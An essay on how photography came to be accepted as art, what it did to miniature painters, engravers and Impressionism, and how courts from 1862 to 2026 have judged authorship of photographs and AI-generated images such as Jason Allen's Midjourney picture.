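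Many photographers responded by making their own work visible. The Pictorialists, whose movement lasted from about 1885 to 1915, accepted the critics' premise that art needs an artist's hand. They sought recognition for photography as art, often through prints that looked hand-worked. In gum printing, for example, the photographer coats paper with pigment in a gum that hardens where light strikes it, then washes away the soft parts. At this stage, the photographer can use a brush to remove a distracting background or leave marks like those in a charcoal drawing.

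The view that art requires the artist's control was a problem for photographers who did not want to retouch. Peter Henry Emerson, a British photographer, argued in *Naturalistic Photography* (1889) that an unretouched photograph could be art if it imitated human vision, with the main subject sharper than its surroundings. After reading new research on how exposure and development determine the relations between a picture's tones, he concluded that photographers had less control than he had thought. Within two years of the book's publication, he publicly withdrew his claim that photography was an art.

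Stieglitz founded the Photo-Secession in New York in 1902 to promote pictorial photography. He published its members in his magazine *Camera Work* from 1903 and opened a gallery for them in 1905. In 1910, 71 years after Daguerre's announcement, the group filled the Albright Art Gallery in Buffalo with some 600 photographs, and the gallery bought several.

### The argument turns round

Within a few years of photography's acceptance as art, leading American photographers had abandoned the painterly style that won it. Stieglitz devoted the last issue of *Camera Work*, in 1917, to Paul Strand, whose sharp pictures of street people, fences and kitchen bowls showed no trace of brushwork. Strand argued that photography's distinctive strength was its objectivity, and that gum prints and other handwork only showed a wish to paint. In 1932 a group of Californian photographers including Ansel Adams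 and Edward Weston named themselves f/64, after a lens setting that keeps near and distant things sharp.

Robinson and the pictorialists had argued that a photograph could be art because it could resemble a painting or a drawing, whereas Strand argued that it could be art because it did something neither could do. He treated exactness, the quality Baudelaire thought the public worshipped, as the point of the medium, and he thought the artist's contribution was seeing and framing the subject. Nadar and Figuier had already said that this contribution lay in the photographer's feeling. Strand's claim was easier to make by 1917, partly because the modern painters whom Stieglitz also exhibited had stopped competing with cameras for likeness.

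The South Kensington Museum in London, now the Victoria and Albert, began collecting photographs in the 1850s, largely as records and teaching aids. American art museums started later but collected photographs as art. The Museum of Fine Arts in Boston accepted a group of Stieglitz's photographs in 1924, and the Metropolitan Museum in New York did so in 1928. Newhall organised a large historical exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in 1937, and three years later the museum opened a department of photography. The time to acceptance therefore depended on who had to be persuaded. Counting from 1839, it took 23 years for a French court, 71 for a gallery in Buffalo, and 101 for a leading museum of modern art to open a permanent department.

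Collectors then extended this new status to older photographs. The J. Paul Getty Museum, which began collecting photographs in 1984, owns nearly two thousand daguerreotypes. According to Lowry and Lowry's book, the largest group is portraits of unidentified sitters, often by unknown photographers. Most were ordinary commercial portraits, the kind that Baudelaire compared to Narcissus's reflection and that Eastlake valued as facts for the family. The museum's curator of photographs rates some of them among the most successful pictures in the collection.

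## What did photography do to painters and to painting?

Photography probably turned a decline in miniature portraits into a collapse, at least in Britain, but many miniaturists found work in the new studios. Engravers who reproduced paintings did well for another two decades, largely because printers could not yet print good photographs in ink. Painters certainly used photographs, but the popular claim that photography drove them to Impressionism and then to abstraction is much harder to support.

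### How fast did miniatures decline?

A portrait miniature was a painted likeness, often in watercolour on ivory, small enough to fit in a brooch or a pocket. In an essay comparing photography with generative AI, Menick mentions that people gave them to mark an engagement or a departure for war. The usual evidence that photography destroyed this trade is that the Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London showed more than 300 miniatures in 1830 and only 33 in 1870.

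Two counts forty years apart can't show when the fall began. Counts for two other years help:

| Year | Miniatures at the Royal Academy |
|---|---|
| 1812 | about 144 |
| 1830 | more than 300 |
| 1838 | more than 200 |
| 1870 | 33 |

The 1812 figure comes from Royal Academy Chronicle's *Gender and the "Present State of … Public Taste"*. The essay gives 144 in one place and 114 in another, but it also puts miniatures at 38 per cent of 384 portraits, which fits 144. Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*, reports the 1838 figure and says about thirty artists painted the works.

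If all four counts are right, the number of miniatures doubled between 1812 and 1830, then fell by roughly a third in the eight years before Daguerre announced his process. Had it kept falling by a third every eight years, the exhibition of 1870 would have had about 40:

$$200 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{4} \approx 40$$

That is close to the actual 33. Photography may still have made a difference. Different people made the counts, perhaps with different ideas of what a miniature was, and there is no reason to assume that an eight-year decline would have continued for another thirty-two. But the calculation shows that the two famous numbers are, by themselves, weak evidence of photography's effect.

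Historians also disagree about when the trade collapsed. Quennell thinks miniatures remained popular until the 1860s, while Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, says they were already rare at the Academy by the late 1850s. The miniaturist Alfred Tidey recalled that photography was "threatening to annihilate" his art in about 1845, when nobody offered to buy his *Boy with White Mice*, although the poet Samuel Rogers had called it "better than Murillo". But the picture was an invented scene, and portrait photographers did not sell such scenes in 1845, so its failure to find a buyer may have had little to do with photography.

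The Academy's catalogues survive, so a count for every year from 1830 to 1870 could show whether the fall became steeper after 1839. The count would include only works that artists submitted and the Academy accepted. A miniaturist with plenty of private customers might not have bothered to exhibit.

### What the number of photographers shows

Photography was barely twenty years old as an occupation in 1860. That year's US census recorded 3,154 daguerreotypists and photographers, compared with 2,994 editors and 627 authors and reporters, according to the Purple Motes blog post *rapid rise of commercial photography*.

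Most of these photographers can't have been living on customers taken from painters. *Miniatures and the Photograph*, a collector's account, cites a Baltimore photographer, Henry Pollock, who said he made 5,500 likenesses a year, and estimates that few miniaturists painted more than 100. If the average American photographer made a tenth as many as Pollock, together they would have produced about 1.7 million portraits a year, enough to occupy more than 17,000 miniaturists, far more than America ever had.

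Photographers found customers among people who could not afford a painted portrait. Eastlake, the critic who valued photographs as facts rather than art, wrote in 1857 that street photographers in London were making portraits of "our lowest servants" for a shilling. By 1862, people had made 105 million photographs in Great Britain, according to an estimate Menick takes from the art historian Aaron Scharf. These figures show that the market for portraits grew enormously, but not how many of the customers would otherwise have paid a painter, so we can't tell from them how much work miniaturists lost.

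### Photographers, colourists and painters of other things

Some miniaturists became photographers almost at once. In *Art and Photography*, a standard history of the subject, Scharf names several who had done so by 1841. Henry Collen, formerly Queen Victoria's miniature painter, became the first professional in London to make calotypes, photographs on paper by Talbot's process. Other miniaturists moved to different kinds of painting.

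Many more painters could find work with photographers, because customers missed the colour of a painted miniature. Eastlake reported that every studio of any note employed artists to touch up, colour and finish its portraits, and paid them at least a pound a day. Over a six-day week, that was several times a skilled craftsman's wage. Some studios took photographs on ivory or imitation ivory, so that the coloured portrait looked much like a painted miniature.

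Lester presents this work as something miniaturists had to do to survive. Eastlake thought many of them had improved, because plenty of inferior miniaturists had a pleasing sense of colour but couldn't draw a head, and the camera now did the drawing for them. Both could be right, since a mediocre painter might welcome a salary that a good one would resent. Eastlake was also describing the best studios, and an artist who tinted shilling portraits in a back street presumably earned less.

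The careers historians can trace probably make the change look easier for painters than it was. Painters who opened photography studios left advertisements and signed photographs, but those who gave up and became clerks left almost nothing for art historians to find.

Painters who continued to make miniatures had to compete with the camera's exactness. *Miniatures and the Photograph* notes that even the best of them, such as the American John Henry Brown, tended to make their work look like photographs.

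### The miniature comes back

In 1863 the South Kensington Museum held a large exhibition of miniatures, which its director hoped would revive the art, but it didn't. Interest in old miniatures continued, and in April 1889 The Spectator reviewed a collection of about two thousand. The revival came in the 1890s, when the Royal Academy again began to show hundreds of miniatures, and it continued to do so for about twenty years. Artists founded the Society of Miniature Painters in London in 1896, and Edward VII gave it a royal charter in 1904. American miniaturists formed a society in 1899.

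Scharf argues that miniatures had become a novelty because photographs were now ordinary. Photographs had also begun to fade, so paint looked like a safer way to preserve a face, and the Arts and Crafts movement was encouraging people to prefer handmade things to manufactured ones. The timing fits Scharf's explanation, since the failed attempt of 1863 came before the Kodak and the successful one came after it. But it fits the Arts and Crafts explanation equally well, and no evidence favors either one.

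Photographs also gave painters in the revival images to work from. W. & D. Downey, photographers to Queen Victoria, may have started the fashion by copying their photographic portraits in watercolour on ivory. American customers sent photographs to Germany and France for painters to copy, and in 1903 a critic complained that such copies were not art.

*Modern Miniature Painting*, an article from the revival period, blames photography for changing what people wanted. The old miniature had been an ornament as well as a likeness, but customers used to photographs now expected obvious realism. During the First World War, families ordered miniatures of men who were fighting or had died, and *Modern Miniatures* (1918) reported that the photograph had not ousted the miniature. The same article also says that miniature painting had become "largely subservient to photography". The trade had recovered,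 but much of what it sold was painted versions of photographs.

### Rooseboom's objection

Hans Rooseboom, a Dutch historian and curator of photography, doubts that photography did painters much harm. Menick summarises and quotes his article "Myths and misconceptions", which argues that historians have repeated the claim of harm without explaining it. Rooseboom writes that there are "barely any hard figures at all" on how many portrait painters there were or what they earned. The existing Dutch evidence shows that miniature painting was declining before photography was invented. The Dutch artists he studied hardly suffered from photography and may even have gained from it.

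In his doctoral thesis, *De schaduw van de fotograaf*, Rooseboom (2006) used tax accounts and occupational censuses to study professional photographers in five Dutch cities from 1839 to 1889. He concludes that photography was probably the least influential of the nineteenth century's important inventions. Few people saw any particular photograph, because newspapers and magazines seldom printed photographs and photographers made copies by hand, producing only a few of each picture.

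That argument is good for photography's influence on public life but weaker for portraits. Only her family needed to see a portrait of somebody's daughter, so a miniaturist could still lose customers to thousands of photographs that nobody outside the sitters' families ever saw.

Scharf and Rooseboom also rely on different kinds of evidence. Scharf quotes individual artists who left miniature painting for photography, which shows how some people responded but not how typical they were. Rooseboom's evidence of an earlier decline shows that photography did not start the trouble in the Netherlands. Photography may still have made it much worse, and in the passage Menick quotes, Rooseboom denies only that photography was *entirely* to blame. Both lack income figures, without which nobody can prove that painters were ruined or that they prospered.

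The Netherlands may also be a poor guide to Britain. Quennell calls the miniature a peculiarly English art, and says no other European country had sustained a flourishing school of miniaturists for nearly four centuries. British miniaturists therefore had more to lose. Judging by the Academy's counts, their trade may have been shrinking by 1838 as well, but it was still large.

Photography very probably hastened the end of the miniature as an everyday purchase in Britain. The best evidence is that established miniaturists took up photography within two years of its announcement, and that by 1857 leading studios were paying artists to colour portraits. There is far less evidence for the broader claim that photography impoverished painters, and Rooseboom is right that historians have mostly assumed it.

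### Why engravers lasted longer

The trade in engraved reproductions of paintings expanded after 1839, even though engravers had seemed the most obvious victims of photography. Fawcett (1986), in *Graphic versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction*, finds that sales and output of reproductive prints rose through the 1840s and 1850s. The dealer Ernest Gambart imported £20,000 worth of prints in 1845. The animal painter Edwin Landseer made a fortune by painting pictures mainly so that publishers could sell prints of them.

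Some engravers did not share in the boom. A group of leading English engravers spent nearly two decades, at their own expense, on a series of prints after paintings in the National Gallery. In 1845, with only 29 plates finished, the unsold stock was sold off cheaply. The group specialised in pure line engraving, which had been losing ground since before photography to quicker methods on steel and to lithography, or drawing on stone. By 1849, a year's issues of the *Art Journal* contained 37 steel engravings and more than 800 wood engravings, which were cheaper because the blocks could be printed together with the type. As with Dutch miniatures, the trade was already in difficulty for reasons other than photography.

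Early cameras could not copy paintings well because photographic plates misrepresented colours and most galleries were too dark. In 1858 the photographer Charles Thurston Thompson had to have Raphael's cartoons taken out of their gallery at Hampton Court to photograph them. The first art history book with photographs, William Stirling's *Annals of the Artists of Spain* (1847–8), showed paintings through photographs of engravings.

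Even a perfect photograph was hard to publish. Rooseboom explains in *Grafiek naar vroege foto's, 1839-1870* that until the 1860s nobody could print photographs in ink well enough to compete with engravers and lithographers. Like Donné, the Austrian Joseph Berres etched daguerreotype plates for printing, but he probably could not get the 200 good prints from one plate that he needed for a small booklet. Publishers could paste in real photographs by hand, but this was slow, and the photographs tended to fade.

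The solution came from gelatine, which, once treated with potassium dichromate, hardens where light strikes it. For a woodburytype, introduced in 1864, the printer exposed a layer of gelatine under a negative and washed away the soft parts, leaving a relief. He pressed this into lead to make a mould, filled the mould with pigmented gelatine and transferred the picture to paper. In a collotype, from 1869, the soft gelatine stayed in place and absorbed water, so greasy ink stuck only to the hardened parts.

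Until then, photography created work for printmakers. When the Dutch publisher Suringar wanted a portrait of the poet Hendrik Tollens for an edition of his works, he preferred the likeness in a photograph, but he had to pay an engraver to copy it because he could not print the photograph. Rooseboom finds many such prints, particularly portraits, most of which follow the photograph closely.

Printmakers had one advantage over photographers, which was that they could depict an event without being there, or even before it happened. In April 1852, an Amsterdam lithographer showed the city authorities his print of the unveiling of Rembrandt's statue, seven weeks before it took place.

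Dutch business reports also suggest that the trade was healthy. In 1867 the Amsterdam chamber of commerce described the city's lithographic printers as busy and buying new equipment. The firms supplied that information themselves and gave no hard figures, so Rooseboom treats it cautiously. He also quotes an Amsterdam newspaper that complained about the threat to engraving, but only in 1869, thirty years after Daguerre's announcement. In the 1880s and 1890s printers adopted the halftone, which breaks a photograph into small dots that can be printed alongside type, and engravers lost most of their remaining work.

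Meanwhile, according to Fawcett, buyers who had once accepted an engraver's interpretation of a painting increasingly wanted an exact copy. Before photography could do the engraver's job, it had already made one expert value an engraver's skill less. After studying photographs, the painter Eugène Delacroix was shocked by the mannerisms in Marcantonio Raimondi's famous engravings after Raphael.

### Did the camera lead to Impressionism?

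In the popular account, the camera took over recording appearances, so painters turned to light, colour and personal impressions, and eventually gave up recognisable subjects. Part of this is easy to document, because many painters used photographs. Delacroix drew from photographs of nude models in the 1850s. Edgar Degas copied horses from Eadweard Muybridge's sequences of animals in motion, which had shown that painters painted the gallop wrong. Conway Morris, in a review of exhibitions on art and photography, adds that Degas was an early buyer of a Kodak, that Paul Cézanne painted a self-portrait from a photograph, and that Claude Monet owned at least four cameras.

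Painters probably used photographs more than is known, because, as Rooseboom points out, they sometimes concealed their photographic sources. When someone suggested that Monet had used a photograph of the Houses of Parliament for his London series, he neither confirmed nor denied it, replying irritably that whether he painted from nature "is nobody's business and is of no importance". Historians have sometimes speculated too freely about such cases. Scharf suggested that Ingres may have used photographs, but Menick finds no evidence for it in Scharf's book.

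Painters could also use a photograph without imitating its look. Cézanne based his self-portrait on a photograph, but his brushwork and colour did not come from it. Monet's London pictures date from around 1900, long after he had developed his style, so even if he used a camera for them, that would be little evidence of where Impressionism came from.

Cropping is the most commonly cited evidence that photography influenced painters' style. Degas's *Place de la Concorde*, from about 1875, cuts off figures at the edge and leaves a large empty space in the middle, like a badly aimed snapshot. Degas could not have learned this from his own Kodak, because the camera did not go on sale until 1888. He could have learned it from the small stereoscopic street views popular from about 1860, some of which cut off passers-by in the same way. He could also have learned it from Japanese woodcuts, which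 reached Paris in large numbers after Japan opened to foreign trade in the 1850s. Hiroshige, for example, often placed a tree trunk or part of an animal in the extreme foreground, with most of it outside the picture. Degas and Monet both collected Japanese prints.

Blur is a similar case. In early street photographs, which needed long exposures, people who walked past left smears or disappeared. Monet painted the crowd in *Boulevard des Capucines* as quick dabs, and in 1874 he showed the picture at the first Impressionist exhibition, in Nadar's former studio. He may not have taken the effect from photographs, since painters had been reducing distant figures to a few strokes for centuries, particularly in sketches. A dab can also suggest movement in someone a photograph would have shown perfectly sharp, whereas a photographic smear records how far a person moved while the shutter was open.

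Outdoor sketching may explain some of the resemblance between Impressionist paintings and photographs. *Musing on Medium* compares landscapes made around Yosemite Valley in the 1860s and 1870s and concludes that photographs were closer to oil sketches made on the spot than to finished studio paintings. Painters had been making such sketches since the eighteenth century. If Impressionists exhibited pictures with the casual framing and rapid finish of a sketch, their work could look photographic even if photography had not influenced it.

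Other changes made such painting easier. In 1841 the American portrait painter John Goffe Rand patented the collapsible metal paint tube, which made oil paint much simpler to carry outdoors. In 1839, the year of the daguerreotype, the chemist Michel Eugène Chevreul published his book on how neighbouring colours affect each other. From the early 1870s the dealer Paul Durand-Ruel bought Impressionist pictures in quantity, which helped the painters survive despite little success at the Salon. Photography, the paint tube and Chevreul's theory all arrived within about two years, so we can't tell from the order of events which of them mattered most. Black-and-white photographs are also an unlikely source of the Impressionists' interest in coloured shadows.

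British painters encountered photography at nearly the same time as the French, and Conway Morris reports that they generally welcomed it. The Pre-Raphaelites, who formed their group in 1848, painted leaves and brickwork in minute detail. Their champion, the critic John Ruskin, had been delighted in 1845 by daguerreotypes of Venice that showed every chip and stain in the stone. Photography may therefore have encouraged exactness in Britain. Baudelaire had expected it to do the same in French painting, and buyers of miniatures did demand more literal likenesses. If photography could push painters towards detail in one place and away from it in another, its arrival alone does not explain why the Impressionists painted less exactly.

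Photography probably did affect painters in smaller ways. Menick describes photographers imitating well-known landscape paintings and painters adopting off-centre arrangements from photographs. Painters who saw photographs every day had more examples of odd framing to choose from, and some probably borrowed from them. To show this for a particular painting, a historian needs a matching photograph that the artist could have seen, or the artist's own account. Such evidence exists for some of Degas's horses. Photography's influence on the Impressionist style as a whole is plausible but unproven.

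### The longer road to abstraction

Photography's link with abstract painting is weaker still. Wassily Kandinsky and others began painting without recognisable subjects around 1910, about seventy years after the daguerreotype. Kandinsky explained his aims in *Concerning the Spiritual in Art* (1911) largely by comparing painting with music, which moves listeners without depicting anything. Piet Mondrian drew on theosophy, a spiritual movement that looked for a hidden order behind appearances.

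Artists do not always know or admit what influenced them, so photography may still have affected painters by making accurate depiction seem less of an achievement. Later critics did use photography to define what was special about painting. *Trompe l'oeil photography's illusion reconsidered* discusses the art historian Michael Fried, who distinguished Gustave Courbet's realism from photography by arguing that a painting is willed, even if unconsciously, while a photograph is automatic. This resembles Eastlake's argument of 1857. But Fried was writing about Courbet a century later, so his interpretation is poor evidence of what painters thought at the time.

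Painters also kept part of the portrait trade. Around 1900, when cameras were cheap and common, John Singer Sargent charged wealthy sitters about a thousand guineas for a full-length portrait and had more commissions than he wanted.

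## Who counts as the author of a picture made with a machine?

French and American judges decided in the nineteenth century that a photographer could be the author of a photograph if he made choices such as the pose and the lighting. The US Copyright Office now applies a similar test to AI pictures and has concluded that a prompt alone isn't enough, although some Chinese courts have been more willing to recognize authorship. Copyright doesn't settle who deserves artistic credit, but judges have to give reasons for their decisions, so court cases contain some of the most careful arguments about how much a person must contribute to be an author.

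### Two portrait cases

Mayer and Pierson ran a fashionable portrait studio in Paris. In 1861 they sued rivals who had copied their photographs of the Italian statesman Cavour and the British prime minister Palmerston. The French copyright law of 1793 protected works of fine art, so the judges had to decide whether a photograph could be one.

Mayer and Pierson lost in January 1862 but won on appeal in April. The appeal judges held that a photograph could, to some degree, be the product of its maker's thought, taste and intelligence. They reasoned that a portrait photographer could leave the imprint of his personality through the sitter's pose and the arrangement of costume and accessories. French courts still look for this imprint, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, a historical archive.

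The painter Ingres and other artists signed a protest in which they called photography a series of entirely manual operations and denied that its results could be compared with works of intelligence and artistic study. France's highest court upheld the ruling that November, but it left judges to decide case by case whether a photograph was artistic and therefore protected.

The Luxembourg magazine forum (2015) credits this case and an American one with giving photography the status of art. The American case concerned a portrait of Oscar Wilde that Napoleon Sarony made in his New York studio in 1882. A printing company copied it 85,000 times and argued that a photograph has no author because it only reproduces what is in front of the camera.

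In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court held that copyright could cover photographs that represented their author's "original intellectual conceptions". If someone disputed the copyright, the photographer had to prove his contribution. Sarony could do so because the trial court had found that he posed Oscar Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. The Court accepted that copyright might not protect an "ordinary" photograph, as the company argued, but expressly left that question undecided.

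### A picture with no human author

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of train tracks made by an AI system he had built. He listed the system, which he called the Creativity Machine, as the picture's author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that American copyright requires a human author.

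The judges pointed to provisions that make little sense for a machine. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights. Thaler's side replies on the Artificial Inventor Project's website that corporations have counted as authors for more than a century. But a corporation acquires that status through its employees' work, and the appeals court required a human author "in the first instance".

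The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), so the refusal doesn't show that the justices agreed with the ruling.

Thaler's case matters less to artists than its publicity suggests, because he told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court said he raised this argument too late. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* points out that the ruling does not settle when a person who contributes to an AI picture becomes its author.

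### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney. The picture shows figures in elaborate dresses in a vast hall, looking through a round window at a bright landscape. It won first place for digital art at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, which angered many artists. That September, Allen applied to register the copyright.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief filed in Allen's later lawsuit, describes how he worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time, about 2,500 in all. He generated four variations of one picture, chose his favourite, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), he spent more than 100 hours on the project.

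The Copyright Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the picture that Midjourney had generated. He declined because he wanted to register the whole work. The Office refused to register it and upheld that decision both times he asked it to reconsider. He sued in September 2024.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and argues that the picture expresses his own idea. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that he also argues nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it had won a state art competition. The prize doesn't help him much, because the government disputes that he decided what the picture looks like, not that it is original or creative. The government also considers his hours of work irrelevant, since American copyright protects original expression, not effort.

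Allen has kept his prompts secret, so outsiders cannot check how much they specified. He said that revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick. He told the Office only that they covered such things as subject, tone, composition and use of colour.

The government therefore relies on Midjourney's guide from the time. In it, the company warned users that the program would randomise anything they left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The government also cites examples of other people's prompts. One user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and got four quite different bunnies. Several had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

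The suit was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law, and no news of a ruling has appeared since. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the judge can only tell the Office to reconsider his application. If he loses, the ruling may have little bearing on newer tools, because the judge has to defer to the Office's findings of fact, which concern Midjourney as it was in 2022.

404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist* reports that Allen planned to sell oil-print reproductions despite the dispute. He can sell the picture without a copyright, but he would need one to stop other people from copying the parts that Midjourney generated.

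### What the Copyright Office will register

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as authors. But people can hold copyright in their own work if it remains perceptible in a generated picture, and in their creative changes to a picture or their arrangement of several pictures.

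The most disputed passage in the Copyright Office's report compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the program makes them (quoted in Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) notes that the Office left room for a different conclusion if prompts ever come to control what a picture looks like.

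Three decisions show how this works:

- **A comic book.** Kristina Kashtanova generated the images for *Zarya of the Dawn* with Midjourney. The Office registered the text and the arrangement of words and images, but not the images themselves.
- **A photograph in the style of Van Gogh.** An applicant took a photograph and had an AI system combine it with *The Starry Night*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, the Office refused in December 2023 because the system had determined how to combine them.
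- **A collage of generated parts.** In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Its maker, Kent Keirsey, had repeatedly selected areas of a generated picture and replaced them. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts, but not each part by itself.

The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and it referred to thousands in its brief a year later. An artist who uses AI therefore usually gets partial protection.

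The line between assistance and authorship is less clear than these examples suggest. The Office treats some AI features as ordinary tools, including those that remove an unwanted object from a picture or make a face look older. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the user doesn't decide what fills the gap or where the wrinkles go either. This criticism is fair, and the Office would be more consistent if it said that such features also make visual choices, but that these are usually too minor to matter.

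### China and Britain

A man named Li used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and in November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised him as its author. A blogger had used the picture without permission and removed his watermark. The judges found that Li had made aesthetic choices by selecting and ordering his prompts, setting the program's parameters and adjusting both after seeing early results. They ordered the blogger to apologise and pay him 500 yuan.

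This test resembles the French one of 1862, since the judges looked for evidence of personal choice in the picture. They agreed with the US Copyright Office that an author must be human, but disagreed with it about whether someone who works through prompts and settings has done enough to count as one.

Later Chinese rulings have differed. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped structure by a man who had refined it in Midjourney and edited it in Photoshop. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer could not produce records showing what she had contributed. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claimant who offered a later reconstruction of the process instead of the original records. If other courts there follow these two refusals, Allen's secret prompts would be a problem in China too.

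Britain took a different approach in 1988. If a computer-generated work has no human author, British law treats the person who made the arrangements needed to create it as its author. This gives the work an owner without requiring that person to have made any artistic choices.

### How much control is enough?

No artist controls everything in a picture. Watercolour runs, and Jackson Pollock could not have predicted where every drop of paint would land. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Copyright Office accepts that a work can involve some randomness and still have an author, and it considers how much a person controlled the result, not how predictable it was.

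Being able to predict what an image generator will produce is different from controlling it. Many generators let the user fix the starting noise, so that the same prompt produces the same picture every time. This makes the picture predictable, but the user has decided no more about it than before.

One way to estimate how much control a person had over a picture is to imagine making it again with all her choices unchanged. Whatever could easily come out differently was not up to her. Four cases show how useful this test is.

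A passer-by takes a snapshot of a father carrying his daughter in front of a church. The passer-by chose where to stand and when to press the button, but not the subjects' clothes, their pose or the colour of the sky. In 1884 the US Supreme Court left open whether copyright covers this kind of picture, but later American judges were lenient about granting it. In 1968 a judge in New York held that copyright could cover Abraham Zapruder's home movie of the Kennedy assassination, partly because Zapruder had chosen the camera, the film and the place to stand.

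Such protection can be narrow. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), about a news photograph much like the one of the father and daughter, the judges found that the photographer's rights did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church against a blue sky. So a snapshot can have an author who is responsible for only a small part of what it shows.

Sarony's posed portrait of Wilde passes this test much more easily, because repeating the sitting with the same pose, costume and light would have produced nearly the same picture. Sarony was responsible for the composition, though not for Wilde's face or manner.

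In one of the government's examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers that differed in shape, shade and the colour of the owl's eyes. The user chose the idea, and the program determined almost everything else. A 500-word prompt would specify more, but the government argues that any written description leaves major elements open.

If that argument requires an author to have chosen every major element, it also rules out the passer-by with the camera, who chose even fewer of them. The better distinction is how her choices affect the picture. If she steps to the left, she can foresee that the church will move behind the father's head, and can check this before pressing the button. A user who changes one word of a prompt may get a different owl, a different table and different light, and sees these changes only after the image is generated.

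The number of edits an artist makes matters less than whether their effects accumulate. The government argues that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. He could only accept a whole picture or try again, although he presumably learned from his failures. An artist using the tools of late 2026 can keep the hall, move one figure, brush over a dress and give the exact code for its new colour. After 300 such edits, many of the picture's visible features are there because she chose them.

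The U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen's case does not concern models released since early 2025 that can edit a picture from instructions in plain English. An artist who edits this way has a much better claim than Allen, at least to the composition. But she may not be the author of the folds in the dress if the program drew them.

### Is a prompter like a patron?

A collector who orders a painting may describe the subject, reject several sketches and approve the final version, but the painter is still the author. The government argues that Allen was in the collector's position. American courts have applied this reasoning to commissions between people. In one case, a builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, but the judges held that the builder was not the drawings' author.

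When the Supreme Court decided Sarony's case, it considered a similar British case from 1883, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London studio had arranged to photograph the Australian cricket team and sent an employee to do it. They claimed to be the authors and lost. One judge held that the author was the person who had "superintended the arrangement" and put the players in position. Under this rule, ordering and paying for a photograph does not make someone its author.

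The comparison with a patron is imperfect, however, because a commissioned painting still has an author, the painter, whereas an image has none if its prompter does not qualify. The Copyright Office also denies that a machine can be an author. Defenders of prompters can ask why the Office treats the program as the artist when it judges the user's contribution, but as a mere machine when it decides who owns the result.

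The government can deny that the user is the author without treating the program as an artist, because a work may have no author. An American court refused copyright for a wildflower garden because its form came largely from nature, and Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. The comparison with a patron helps illustrate the government's argument, but the argument depends on where the visible details came from.

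### Selection and revision

Allen's best reply is that artists often make accidents their own. He relies on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 ruling about engraved copies of old paintings, in which the judges suggested that a copyist who slipped when startled by thunder could adopt the mistake as his own. National Law Review similarly observes that many artists work by repetition and keep small random acts that turn out well, as Pollock did.

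The government answers that the copyist's slip came from his own hand. Pollock's drips also depended on how he moved his arm, whereas Allen adopted entire pictures that a program had generated. This difference is real, but selection still has value. Photographers often take dozens of frames and publish one, and people usually regard that choice as part of the photographer's art.

A rough calculation shows how much selection can contribute. If each yes-or-no decision halves the number of candidates, choosing one picture from Allen's first 2,496 takes about eleven decisions:

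$$\log_2(624 \times 4) \approx 11.3$$

Choosing one photograph from a roll of 36 takes only about five bits of information. By this measure, Allen did more selecting than most photographers do. But a photographer also shapes every frame on the roll by choosing where to stand and when to press the button. The figure for Allen also leaves out whatever he contributed by rewriting his prompts. That could be more than he contributed by selecting, but nobody can tell without the prompts.

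Allen also cites Farley's *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography* for the claim that Sarony had assistants who staged the scene and operated the camera. The government calls this irrelevant because the Supreme Court didn't consider it. That may be right as a matter of law, but the assistants' role matters to the broader question of authorship. If they did much of the staging, Sarony may have been closer to a director than the judgment implies. He could still be the author if they carried out his arrangement, but that is less plausible if he only approved theirs.

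In the art world, selecting an object can be enough to count as the author of a work. Art historians usually credit *Fountain* to Marcel Duchamp, although he did not design or make the urinal he submitted to an exhibition under that title in 1917. The two experienced artists who told Jovanovska and colleagues that authorship belongs to whoever has the concept would presumably agree. But Duchamp gets credit for choosing a urinal and presenting it as art, not for its shape. A prompter can likewise deserve credit for an idea and a well-judged choice without being the author of everything in the picture.

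## Did other machines in the arts meet the same reception?

Critics made much the same complaints about later machines as they had about the camera, but the effects on working artists varied widely. Sound film fits the reassuring story about photography worst, because film flourished as an art while about half of America's theatre musicians lost their theatre work within two years.

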